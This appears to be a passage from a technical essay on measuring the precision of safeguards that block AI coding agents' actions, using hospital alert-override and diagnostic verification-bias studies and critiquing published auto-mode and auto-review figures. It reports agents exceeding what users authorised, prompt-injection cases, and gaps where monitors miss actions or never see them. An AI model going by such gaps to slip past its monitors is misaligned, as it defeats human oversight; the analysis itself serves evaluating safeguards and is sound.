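Hospital data include far more overrides than any of these experiments, but they are less informative about the selection ratio. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. Reviewers accepted 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts but only 2.2% of overrides of alerts suggesting a different drug because of the patient's kidney function.

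If prescribers distinguish well between types of alert, they should override most often where overriding is usually right. Poly and colleagues list the two rates from this study. The last two columns below are calculated from these rates. The calculation counts an alert as right if the override was inappropriate, which is only an approximation.

| Alert type | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Selection ratio if all heeded alerts were right | Selection ratio if no heeded alerts were right |
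|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 81.9% | 96.5% | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| Drug interaction | 68.2% | 62.0% | 0.45 | 1.75 |
| Duplicate drug | 51.9% | 98.0% | 0.02 | 1.95 |

Allergy and interaction alerts fit the expected pattern. Prescribers overrode allergy alerts more often than interaction alerts, and reviewers judged a larger share of the allergy overrides appropriate. Duplicate-drug alerts do not fit, because prescribers overrode barely half of them although nearly every override was appropriate. Perhaps the alerts they heeded pointed to real duplicates, in which case prescribers were very good at telling correct duplicate alerts from false ones. Or perhaps they cancelled harmless orders just because an alert appeared.

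The last two columns show why we can't choose between these readings from the data. Per 1,000 allergy alerts, prescribers overrode 819, about 29 of them inappropriately, and heeded 181. If all 181 heeded alerts were right, prescribers overrode 29 of 210 correct alerts and all 790 mistaken ones, for a ratio of 0.14. If none of the 181 were right, they overrode all 29 correct alerts and 790 of 971 mistaken ones, for a ratio of 1.23. The published figures therefore fit both excellent judgement and judgement slightly worse than chance. Narrowing the range requires reviewing the heeded alerts too, as Park and colleagues did in Seoul.

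Hospital data show that some prescribers override far more than others. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 584 prescribers who received 4,120 alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. The 544 prescribers with 20 alerts or fewer overrode 70% on average. The other 40 received almost half of all the alerts and overrode 90.5%. This looks like the decline that Anthropic found over a session, but those 40 may also treat more patients with poor but stable kidney function, for whom the usual drug may be reasonable.

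Reviewers examined 289 of those overrides, made by 35 prescribers, and judged 29.4% appropriate. Overrides by prescribers who overrode less often were only slightly more likely to be appropriate. The small difference suggests that these prescribers mostly overrode fewer alerts of every kind, rather than judging better which alerts to override. A user's override rate is therefore a poor basis for an agent team to decide how much to trust that user's overrides.

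### Call screeners who corrected a faulty score

A software fault provides better evidence that people can tell when a machine is wrong. Workers at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20 for the risk to the child. Reports at the top of the scale for one outcome, removal of the child from the home, were labeled "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close them without an investigation.

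For more than a year, the tool computed some of its inputs incorrectly, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions. The mandatory label resembles a warning that a user can override with some effort. Workers overrode it, by not investigating, for 34% of the reports that carried it and for 43% of those that carried it only because of the fault.

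The 34% override rate is an average over correct and mistaken labels. Workers overrode mistaken labels 43% of the time, so they must have overridden correct ones less than 34% of the time. The selection ratio is therefore below 34/43, or 0.79. A label counts as correct here if a properly working tool would have applied it, whether or not the child was in danger.

The workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underestimated families they investigated in that band received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families, so the workers had noticed a real difference. Outcomes exist only for the reports they chose to investigate, which is the selective labels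 problem again. Workers showed no such clear pattern for scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

This asymmetry limits what we can learn about overrides from the study. A score that is too low corresponds to a danger that a safeguard misses, so there is no warning to override. A score that is too high corresponds to a mistaken warning. The workers' most impressive corrections were therefore of scores that correspond to missed dangers, while the evidence on mistaken warnings is the smaller difference between 34% and 43%.

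De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did as well as they did, but could not test them. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a report without a score. The tool gave no explanation that might have persuaded them to stop checking for themselves. A developer who knows what is on a branch is in a similar position when a safeguard warns about deleting it. Someone who has asked an agent to send a report, and sees only a file name and a recipient, has no separate record to check and may never have done the task by hand.

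## Correcting the estimate

Selection ratios vary too much between groups of users for a team to use one measured elsewhere, so it has to correct the harm rate among overrides with its own evidence. Every correction uses something else, such as a reviewer's forecast or the outcomes of similar warnings, in place of the missing outcomes of heeded warnings. In general, the less a team assumes about its users, the more work the correction takes.

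### Reviewing heeded warnings as well

A team can draw a random sample of heeded warnings and ask reviewers whether each action would have done harm. In the running example, discerning users overrode 780 of 1,000 warnings, and 60 of those actions did harm. If reviewers examine 55 of the 220 heeded warnings and judge that 35 of the actions would have done harm, the estimate for all 220 is 140. Precision is then (60 + 140) / 1,000, or 20%, with a sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way. Without any reviews, precision could be anywhere from 6% to 28%.

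Park and colleagues sampled both overridden and heeded alerts in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. Between August 2019 and June 2020, physicians there entered 374,133 medication orders, and 39,286 of them set off an alert. Each alert was a line of text beside the order, and the physician could continue without responding to it. The log therefore recorded an alert as overridden if the order stayed the same, and as heeded if the physician changed or deleted it. For each of 20 drugs, the researchers drew ten overridden alerts at random and up to ten heeded ones. Five drugs had fewer than ten heeded alerts, so the sample had 200 overridden alerts and 182 heeded ones.

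Going by the log, reviewers found 14 of the 200 overridden alerts relevant to the patient (7.0%) and 14 of the 182 heeded ones (7.7%). From the log alone, it would appear that physicians chose without regard to whether the alert was right, and that the overrides by themselves gave the correct precision.

However, the medical records showed that physicians often deleted an order after an alert and then re-entered it. The researchers counted an alert as overridden if the same patient got an identical prescription within 48 hours. This raised the number of overrides from 200 to 355 out of 382 alerts, or 92.9%. About 155 of the 182 alerts that seemed to have been heeded were overridden.

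| | Relevant among overridden alerts | Relevant among heeded alerts |
|---|---|---|
| According to the log | 14 of 200 (7.0%) | 14 of 182 (7.7%) |
| Counting repeat orders as overrides | 15 of 355 (4.2%) | 13 of 21 (62%) |

The second row comes from the study's cross-classification of alerts and responses, and leaves out six cases in which reviewers could not judge the response. Once the repeat orders are in the right column, the physicians look quite discerning. They overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts (54%) and 340 of the 354 irrelevant ones (96%), a selection ratio of 0.56. A hospital that looked only at true overrides would have estimated that 4.2% of alerts were relevant, but the share in the whole sample was 7.3%.

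Part of that gap may come from the definition of relevance. Park and colleagues called an alert relevant if it suited the patient's condition and helped the physician with the prescription. An alert that changed the physician's mind meets the second condition more easily, so reviewers may have been more likely to call heeded alerts relevant. An agent team can avoid this by hiding the user's decision from the people who judge the risk.

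The 7.3% does not describe the whole system, in which 728 drugs set off alerts, because the researchers picked only alerts that physicians often overrode. They also left out drug-interaction alerts and any that were hard to judge. They drew about the same number of cases for each drug, although sodium bicarbonate had set off 2,125 alerts and one antibiotic only 271, so an estimate for all 20 drugs would have to weight each drug by its number of alerts.

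The sample was designed to hold nearly as many heeded alerts as overridden ones, so the 92.9% is not the department's override rate either. An earlier study of the same system, which relied on the log alone, found an override rate of 61.9%. Reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant (κ = 0.47). With 14 relevant alerts in each group, the study could not have detected a five-point difference in either direction between the two percentages in the first row.

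### Forecasts for actions that never ran

When a user heeds a warning, reviewers cannot see what would have happened if the user had overridden it. *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (2003) examined random samples of 67 heeded and 122 overridden alerts from five practices. Three patients had an adverse drug event after an override and none did after a heeded alert, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.55). Even a clear difference would not have measured the alerts' precision, because patients whose doctors heeded the alert did not take the drug.

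A team that reviews heeded warnings therefore has observed outcomes for overridden actions and forecasts for heeded ones. In medicine, *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) calls this differential verification and warns against treating the two kinds of label as interchangeable. It describes a study of a simple elbow test for ruling out fractures. Patients with a positive test had an X-ray, while most of those with a negative test got a phone call a week or so later, and the published result combined the two. When de Groot and colleagues used only X-rays, including those of 181 patients who had one despite a negative test, the test's negative results were less reliable than reported and fell short of the 97% that the test needed. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that the error can go in either direction.

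An agent team can measure its reviewers' errors by having them also forecast whether the overridden actions would do harm, without seeing what happened, and comparing the forecasts with the outcomes. Suppose the reviewers recognise every harmful action but also call a fifth of the harmless ones harmful. In the running example, they would expect harm from 204 of the 780 overridden actions, when only 60 did harm. The comparison would show that they wrongly flagged 144 of the 720 harmless actions, or 20%.

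The same reviewers would expect harm from 71% of the heeded actions. To correct this, the team subtracts the false alarm rate and divides by the difference between the reviewers' detection rate and their false alarm rate:

y = (0.71 − 0.20) / (1.00 − 0.20) = 0.64

The corrected estimate equals the true share in the example. The correction works only if reviewers make mistakes as often on heeded actions as on overridden ones. Their error rates may differ if the heeded actions are more obscure, such as an upload to an address nobody on the team recognises.

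### Weighting by what the log records

Reviewing takes time, so a team may first want to see what it can estimate from its log. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test, because only some patients have the definitive examination, such as a biopsy. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. As de Groot and colleagues describe it, researchers group patients by test result, find the share with the disease among those in each group who had the definitive examination, and apply that share to the rest of the group.

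In this simplest form, the method would not change the estimate of how often a safeguard is right. Every warning is a positive result, and if doctors choose whom to examine only by test result, the share of correct positives among examined patients is already unbiased. The useful version also groups cases by other recorded information that affected who was examined. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, which concerns breast cancer diagnosis, uses imaging and clinical findings. A team with an agent could use the rule that fired, the kind of target and whether the user was in an interactive session.

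Suppose a safeguard issued 600 warnings about deletions and 400 about uploads to outside addresses.

| | Deletions | External uploads | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Overridden | 540 | 80 | 620 |
| Harmful among overridden | 27 | 20 | 47 |
| Harm rate among overrides | 5% | 25% | 7.6% |
| Estimated harmful among all warnings | 30 | 100 | 130 |

The raw harm rate among overrides is 47 out of 620, or 7.6%. It is low because deletions make up 87% of the overrides but only 60% of the warnings. Applying each type's harm rate to all its warnings gives 30 harmful deletions and 100 harmful uploads, so the weighted estimate of block precision is 13%. With w as each type's share of the warnings and x as its harm rate among overrides, the calculation is

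p = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂ = 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% = 13%

*Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies* (Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) describes an equivalent calculation called inverse probability weighting. Each case with a known outcome counts as one divided by the chance that its outcome would be known. Users overrode 90% of the deletion warnings, so each deletion that ran counts as 1.11 warnings. They overrode 20% of the upload warnings, so each upload that ran counts as 5. The 27 harmful deletions and 20 harmful uploads then count as 130 in total, as before.

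### When users know more than the log

Weighting assumes that, among warnings that look the same in the log, users override harmful and harmless actions equally often. In their work on selective labels, Liu and colleagues need the same assumption to get a single answer rather than a range, and they also need every kind of case to have some chance of being observed.

The assumption is doubtful for uploads. The log may hold a file name and an address, while the user knows that one file is a press release and another is a customer list. Suppose users override 10% of the warnings about harmful uploads and 30% of those about harmless ones, a selection ratio of one third. If 200 of the 400 uploads are harmful, 20 harmful and 60 harmless uploads run. The log still shows 80 overrides and 20 harms, as before, but there are 200 harmful uploads instead of 100, and block precision is 23% instead of 13%.

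The team can't tell from the log which of these is true, but it can calculate how much the answer depends on the selection ratio. The table varies the ratio for uploads and keeps the ratio for deletions at 1.

| Selection ratio among uploads | Harmful uploads (of 400) | Block precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 7% |
| 1 | 100 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 19% |
| 0.33 | 200 | 23% |

The estimate for deletions is less uncertain because only 60 of the 600 have no outcome. But if the selection ratio is also one third for deletions, about 82 would be harmful instead of 30, and overall precision would be 28%. A ratio of 3 is impossible here because it would imply only about 10 harmful deletions, and the team has already seen 27.

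De Groot and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis where unrecorded information may have affected who was examined, because no one can tell from the data whether it did. Comparing the recorded features of overridden and heeded warnings, as Naaktgeboren and colleagues suggest, is still worthwhile, because a difference between the two groups would make the raw harm rate suspect. Even if the groups look alike, users may have been choosing based on something the log leaves out.

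A prostate screening study shows when the assumption is believable. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analysed 403 participants who each had three screening tests. Anyone with a positive result was supposed to have a biopsy, but 17 of them withdrew first. These 17 resembled the participants who stayed and did not know which of their tests was positive, so they were plausibly about as likely to have cancer as those who stayed and had the same results. Users of an agent, by contrast, see the proposed action and may know the file.

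Recording more about each warning brings the assumption closer to the truth but splits the data into smaller groups. In the prostate study, 221 participants had three negative results, and only one had a biopsy, which was done because software had detected a lesion. The weighting formula would assign that person's result to the other 220. A team that groups its warnings by rule, target, user and time of day will soon have groups like this one.

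When many features matter, de Groot et al. and Naaktgeboren et al. prefer *multiple imputation*. The researcher uses a statistical model to predict each missing outcome from all the recorded features, and repeats this to create several complete datasets. The estimate is the average of the results from these datasets, and the spread between the results adds to its margin of error. This method handles many features better than weighting does, but it relies on the same assumption about what users knew.

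### Measuring the selection ratio with seeded tests

A team can estimate the selection ratio directly by planting warnings about actions it wrote itself. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review, found 48 methods for correcting partly verified diagnostic data. It separates methods that assume that whether a result is missing depends only on recorded information from methods that don't. The planted warnings supply the extra information that methods without this assumption need.

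Suppose the team plants 100 warnings about harmful uploads and 100 about harmless ones, spread over many users. The software shows each warning but never runs the upload. Users override 10 of the harmful ones and 30 of the harmless ones, so the selection ratio is 10/30, or 0.33. In the real record, 20 of the 80 overridden uploads did harm, or odds of 1 to 3. Dividing those odds by 0.33 gives 1 to 1, so half of the 400 uploads were harmful, and overall precision is 23%.

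The team can check the result by dividing the number of harmful uploads that ran by the share of harmful uploads that users override in the test. If users override one in ten, the 20 that ran must have come from about 200, which agrees with the first calculation. If they had instead overridden 20% of harmful uploads and 60% of harmless ones in the test, the selection ratio would still be 0.33 and would still give 200 harmful uploads, but the check would give only 100. A large disagreement is a reason to distrust the test, since planted warnings should get about the same response as real ones.

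Even 200 planted warnings leave a wide margin of error. With 10 and 30 overrides, the 95% interval for the selection ratio runs from about 0.17 to 0.65, which puts overall precision between 17% and 29% before counting uncertainty in the harm rate. If users override only 1% of the warnings about harmful actions, as they might in auto mode, a team would need to plant about 1,000 such warnings to see 10 overrides.

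The choice of harmless actions also affects the selection ratio. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) evaluates approval systems for coding agents on dangerous tasks paired with harmless "twins". Twins are a fair test of whether people notice danger, because the two actions look much alike. But the harmless actions that a real safeguard flags may be easier to recognise as harmless, like a deletion in a temporary folder. Users would override those warnings more readily, so a test built entirely from twins could put the ratio too close to 1. Copying the harmless actions from a reviewed random sample of past warnings is better.

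The planted harmful actions should also be the kind the safeguard catches. On one of the test sets in *Shall We Approve?*, Claude Code's auto mode blocked the command that caused the harm in only 3.9% of dangerous tasks, and blocked the same share of harmless twins. If a team planted warnings on actions like these, it would learn how users respond to warnings that the safeguard almost never gives. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, which planted its commands in ordinary prompts, had a different problem.

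Seeded tests also interrupt users' real work, and people who learn that some warnings are fake may start to treat real ones as tests. A team should tell its users that tests happen, without saying when, and keep them rare.

### Treating consistent refusals as correct

None of the calculations so far works for a kind of action that users never allow. Suppose the safeguard also issued 100 warnings about commands that drop a production database, and users heeded every one. With no overrides, there is no harm rate to weight or to multiply by a selection ratio.

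In their 2018 paper on selective labels, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using people's agreement to fill in missing outcomes. They first train a model to predict the human decision from the recorded features. If the model predicts less than a 5% chance that a person would make the decision that reveals the outcome, they use the human judgement as the label. They keep the observed outcomes for all other cases and use inverse probability weighting to correct the remaining bias. For an agent, this means counting a warning as right if users almost never override warnings like it.

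Precision across the 1,100 warnings is 21% if all 100 database warnings count as right and 12% if none do. The nine-point difference depends entirely on the users' judgement, which is probably sound about whether to drop a production database.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on referrals to the Allegheny County child abuse hotline, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. It made no difference to overall performance on the real data, probably because there were few referrals that workers were nearly certain to reject. It helped greatly on a second dataset, in which the researchers had altered the decisions and outcomes, but they had set the outcome of every consistently rejected referral to safe. This second test therefore shows how much the method helps when people who agree are right, but not how often they are right.

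De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that experts can agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that nobody can detect this from the observed data alone. Users of coding agents could easily share such a belief. If most of them find a forced recursive delete alarming, they may all refuse to delete a temporary build folder that nobody needs, and the method would count each refusal as a harm prevented.

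The method can fail more badly in auto mode, where many blocks stand without any decision by the user. If users override 2% of all warnings, the override rate for every kind of warning may fall below the 5% threshold. The method would then label nearly all the heeded warnings as right and put the safeguard's precision close to 100%, even though users had made no decision about most of them. A team should apply the method only to warnings that a user saw and answered.

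The correction should also account for how many users the agreement comes from, since a hundred refusals from two cautious users are not a consensus. The 2021 paper deals with a similar problem, where only one expert has judged each case. It estimates how much each expert's past decisions influence the model's prediction, and treats a prediction as consistent only if it doesn't depend on one or a few people.

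Agreement among several AI models is no safer as a source of labels. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark on when agents should act and when they should ask, had three leading models label its cases without seeing the answers. All three gave the same label 95.3% of the time. The benchmark still uses its owner's labels for scoring and uses the models' agreement only to check whether others can reproduce them. Similarly, a team building an agent could have reviewers examine 20 of the 100 database warnings. If several were about an empty test copy, users were refusing because of the word "production".

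### Running what users stopped

If a team has saved the state of a project folder, it can safely test a blocked deletion by running it on a copy and seeing which files disappear. It should also replay some overridden actions, because their real outcomes are known. If the copy does not reproduce those outcomes, its results for actions that users abandoned after a warning are not reliable either. Replay is little use for an upload or a change to a live service, because the harm depends on people and systems outside the copy.

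*AgentGuard* (2026) evaluates a set of learned guardrails for a coding agent in a related way. Reviewers compared 300 runs with the guardrails to runs of the same agent without them, and agreed closely on the effects (Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two reviewers, was 0.81). In 129 runs the guardrails prevented an abnormal action that had occurred without them. In 55 runs the agent left harmless work undone. Comparing whole runs shows what the agent did after the block, which replaying a single command does not. But an agent may act differently each time it attempts a task, so some of the 129 differences could be due to chance. A team would need several runs of each task to find out.

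The length of the replay matters too. In *Shall We Approve?*, one system had no approval step but let the agent revert its changes. The agent reverted at least once in 66 of 102 dangerous runs. Only 3 of those 66 runs ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs without a revert. A replay that stops right after the dangerous command would count many of the 66 as harmful.

The remaining option is to let a few randomly chosen blocked actions run for real. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses a fast model that decides which of an agent's proposed actions to run and then learns from the results. If the model wrongly scores an action as worthless, the action never runs, so the score is never corrected. Randomizing among the actions that pass the threshold does not help, because those below it still never run. The paper proposes giving every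 action some minimum chance of running.

A team could let a random 2% of 5,000 warnings about reversible deletions pass silently. If 12 of those 100 deletions destroy something the user needed, precision for this kind of warning is about 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 20%. This estimate doesn't depend on users' judgement, because they never see the warnings. But the team is knowingly allowing actions that its safeguard flagged, so it needs users' consent and, before each deletion, a snapshot that can restore everything. It could not defend doing the same with uploads, which a snapshot can't undo.

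### What small counts allow

If a team sees no harm in 300 overrides, the true harm rate among overrides could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. With a selection ratio of one third, a 1% harm rate among overrides would mean a precision of about 3%, so the team can't conclude that all its warnings are mistaken.

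This also assumes that the 300 overrides are independent. If one user approved the same cleanup command 200 times, the team has closer to 101 separate cases, and the upper limit is about 3% before any correction for selection. The team can calculate a margin of error that allows for this by repeatedly resampling its users, keeping each person's overrides together, and measuring how much the estimate changes.

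Corrections magnify the problem because they make a few outcomes stand for many. In the weighting example, 20 of the 80 overridden uploads were harmful, a rate of 25% with a 95% interval of about 17% to 36%. Each of those uploads counts as five warnings, so changing one label moves overall precision by half a percentage point. The weighted estimate of 13% has an interval of about 9% to 17%, nearly twice as wide as the interval around the raw 7.6%. The weighted estimate is still better if its assumption holds.

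Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how unstable such estimates can be. In their example, 400 of 500 patients have a normal scan, and 40 of those have a biopsy. If the biopsies find two cancers, the corrected estimate is that the scan detects 77% of cancers. If they find only one, the estimate is 87%, so a single patient changes the result by ten points.

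In simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, about 10% had the definitive examination. The test's true accuracy was set at 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five samples from the same population gave corrected values from 0.55 to 0.85. The average over 2,000 repetitions was close to the truth, but the calculated 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. A team that corrects its estimate using only a few outcomes should therefore expect its stated margin of error to be too narrow as well.

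In the simulations, verifying more cases overall did not solve the problem if the scarce kind of case stayed scarce. For an agent team, reviewing forty upload warnings that users heeded would improve the estimate far more than another thousand overridden deletion warnings, which would add almost nothing.

### Choosing a correction

If the team assumes nothing about the 380 heeded warnings in the weighting example, block precision could be anywhere from 4.7% to 42.7%. Any narrower estimate requires one of the assumptions in the table.

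| Correction | Assumption | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a random sample of heeded warnings | Reviewers judge heeded actions as accurately as overridden ones | Reviewers' time; saved state for each warning | Their forecasts for overridden actions don't match the outcomes, or reviewers disagree |
| Let a few blocked actions run at random | The random choice covers every warning of that kind | Real harm, so only for actions the team can undo | Staff remove the risky-looking cases by hand |
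| Replay blocked actions on a copy | The copy behaves like the real system | Engineering work and storage | Replayed overrides don't reproduce their known outcomes |
| Weight by recorded features | Among similar warnings, users' choices are unrelated to harm | Little, if the log is good | The estimate shifts when the team adds a feature, or users cite facts missing from the log |
| Measure the selection ratio with seeded tests | Users treat planted warnings like real ones | Interruptions, some loss of trust, and hundreds of planted warnings | The ratio and the direct count give different totals |
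| Count consistent refusals as correct | Users who agree are right | Little, plus a small check by reviewers | Reviewers find harmless actions among the refusals, or the refusals come from a few users or from blocks nobody saw |

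## Judging published figures that rest on user approvals

A team with too few overrides to estimate block precision may turn to the figures that developers publish about their own safeguards. Many of those figures depend on what users approved or refused, so they can have the same selection problems as the team's own log. Four questions are worth asking of any of them:

- Who decided which actions were harmful, and what did they know?
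- Which actions never reached the safeguard, or never reached a user?
- What is the figure a share of?
- Is it block precision, or some other rate?

### Where the 0.4% and the 17% come from

Anthropic's two error rates for auto mode, published in March 2026 and quoted earlier, have different denominators. The 0.4% is a share of 10,000 employee tool calls that Anthropic counted as harmless. The 17% is a share of 52 dangerous actions in which the agent, while trying to help, exceeded what the user had authorised. Neither figure is precision, which is the share of blocks that are correct.

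Anthropic drew its sample of 52 from sessions in which an employee had denied an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. If an employee approved a dangerous action and nobody noticed the damage, the sample could not include that action.

The classifier probably misses a larger share of those unnoticed actions. An action that an employee readily approved is likely to look routine, and the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it may treat the action as routine too. The study of 1,053 testers fits this, since the classifier missed 4% of the dangerous commands that testers refused and 12% of those they approved. If agents attempted 200 dangerous actions and only 52 were noticed, a classifier that missed 9 of the 52 and 40% of the other 148 would have a true miss rate of 34%, twice the published figure.

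Anthropic also used the 52 actions to tune the first of the classifier's two stages and to compare alternative designs, so the classifier would probably do worse on a fresh set of 52. Anthropic avoided this problem in its later work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which wrote synthetic attacks and held one set back. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the other attacks, the classifier caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The sample of 52 is also small, and nine misses give a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the miss rate.

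Anthropic does not explain how it knew that the 10,000 calls were harmless. If it assumed so because they came from ordinary work, it counted all 40 or so blocks as mistakes, including any that stopped something dangerous. Suppose 10 of the calls were dangerous and the classifier blocked 8 of them. Correcting for this would lower the error rate only from 0.40% to 0.32%, but it would raise precision from zero to 20%, because 8 of the 40 blocks were right.

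It is also unclear whether the sample included file reads and edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. If it did, and only a third of the sampled calls reached the classifier, the 40 blocks would be 1.2% of the calls the classifier checked.

### From error rates to precision

Precision depends on the *base rate*, or how common dangerous actions are among those the safeguard judges. The table extends the earlier calculation to a wider range of base rates, using the same error rates and 10,000 harmless calls in each row.

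| Dangerous calls per 10,000 harmless | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Block precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 40 | 95% |

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

correct blocks / mistaken blocks = (share of dangerous actions blocked / share of harmless actions blocked) × (dangerous actions / harmless actions)

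For the March figures, the first fraction is 0.83 / 0.004, or about 208, so blocks are right half the time when there is one dangerous call for every 208 harmless ones. Anthropic published no base rate, and a team can't infer one from how often users refuse, just as it can't infer precision from an override rate.

Uncertainty about the base rate affects precision far more than doubts about the 17% miss rate do. With 10 dangerous calls per 10,000 harmless ones, a true miss rate of 34% would lower precision only from 17% to 14%. The more serious consequence is that twice as many dangerous actions would run.

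The classifier's two stages show that higher precision can come with lower safety. The first stage, a quick filter, blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. At 10 dangerous calls per 10,000 harmless ones, precision would be 1% with the first stage alone and 17% with both. But the second stage also releases some dangerous actions that the first had caught, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

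The share of sessions that contain a block is an even worse measure of precision. Anthropic cites Gusto's report that about 10% of sessions included a denial as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But if the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. Gusto's figure is therefore about what we would expect if its sessions were roughly that long and contained nothing dangerous. The classifier may have improved since March, and sessions vary in length, but we still can't tell from the 10% how many of the blocks were correct.

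### When a user's approval counts as the right answer

OpenAI's main figure for auto-review uses users' approvals more directly. Trębacz and colleagues measured the reviewer's acceptance rate "against user-approved queries" in a sample of OpenAI's own Codex sessions from March 2026, and found that it accepted 99.1% of requests to go beyond the sandbox.

If the user's approval is taken as the right answer, every denial of an approved request is a mistake. This is reasonable for measuring usability, which is how Trębacz and colleagues use the figure. It shows that the reviewer would rarely block a request the user was going to approve, but it provides no information about precision. For example, if the reviewer denied 90 of 10,000 approved requests, all 90 denials would count as mistakes, even if some of them were right.

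| Dangerous requests among the 10,000 | Dangerous requests denied | Harmless requests denied | Acceptance rate | Block precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 99.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 18 | 72 | 99.1% | 20% |
| 100 | 90 | 0 | 99.1% | 100% |

If a reviewer is scored by how often it agrees with users on requests they approved, one that approved everything would score 100%, and one that denied more of the dangerous requests in the sample would score lower. The sample also leaves out the requests users refused, where a denial would have matched the user's decision.

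Trębacz and colleagues themselves give reasons to distrust user approvals as a measure of accuracy. They say OpenAI built auto-review partly because some users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, through fatigue or lack of expertise.

They also report an "effective approval rate" of 99.93%, whose denominator is every action in the deployment, including those the reviewer had no opportunity to deny because they stayed inside the sandbox. In the Codex snapshot described earlier, the seven denials are about 1% of the 720 reviewed actions and 0.07% of all 10,000 actions.

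Some of those unreviewed actions can do harm. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer does not run when the sandbox already permits a command, and the sandbox normally lets Codex edit files in the project folder. *Shall We Approve?* leaves Codex out of its comparison of approval systems because most of the harms in its tests happen inside the workspace and would not reach Codex's reviewer under the default settings.

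To measure safety, Trębacz and colleagues used test cases, many of them synthetic, because OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It also denied 99.3% of the prompt-injection cases (where hidden instructions had misled the agent) that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowered the prompt-injection rate to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. If so, some of the misses were correct approvals, and the rate depends on who decides what counts as serious.

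Another of their figures, 96.1% on the MonitoringBench benchmark, is a percentage of whole sessions. The reviewer gets credit if it would reject any action in a dangerous session, so it could score a success by rejecting a harmless step and then allowing the damaging one.

Putting the 90.3% and the 0.9% of requests denied into the odds formula above gives a precision of 9% if there are 10 dangerous requests per 10,000 harmless ones. The formula needs the base rate per request, so a team that uses its base rate per action will get the wrong precision. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous and all 10 led to requests to leave the sandbox, there would be 10 dangerous requests among 720, and precision would be 59%. Both results also assume that synthetic cases are as easy to catch as real ones and that all the denied requests were harmless. The second assumption is the same one used to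 count user approvals as correct.

### Judging every action instead

Researchers can do without approvals if they decide in advance what the user has authorised. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 ambiguous requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. One asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" in a system that also holds similarly named jobs belonging to other people.

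For each request, the researchers first listed the targets the user had authorised. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode then worked on the task in an isolated container with simulated command-line tools. It attempted 253 actions that would change something. A second model, Claude Opus, compared each action with the list, and an action counted as unsafe if it affected anything the user had not authorised.

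| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked the action | 27 | 22 |
| Classifier allowed the action | 64 | 47 |
| Action ran without reaching the classifier | 51 | 42 |

Of the 49 blocks, 27 were right, so precision was 55%. The label depended on what the action would affect, so nobody had to guess the outcomes of blocked actions. However, the label is for breaches of authority, some of which do no harm.

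The classifier performed far worse here than the March error rates would suggest, even though its precision of 55% is much higher than the 17% those rates imply at a low base rate. It blocked 30% of the unsafe actions and 32% of the safe ones. Its precision was 55% because 57% of the actions the researchers tested were unsafe, so blocking actions at random would have been right about as often.

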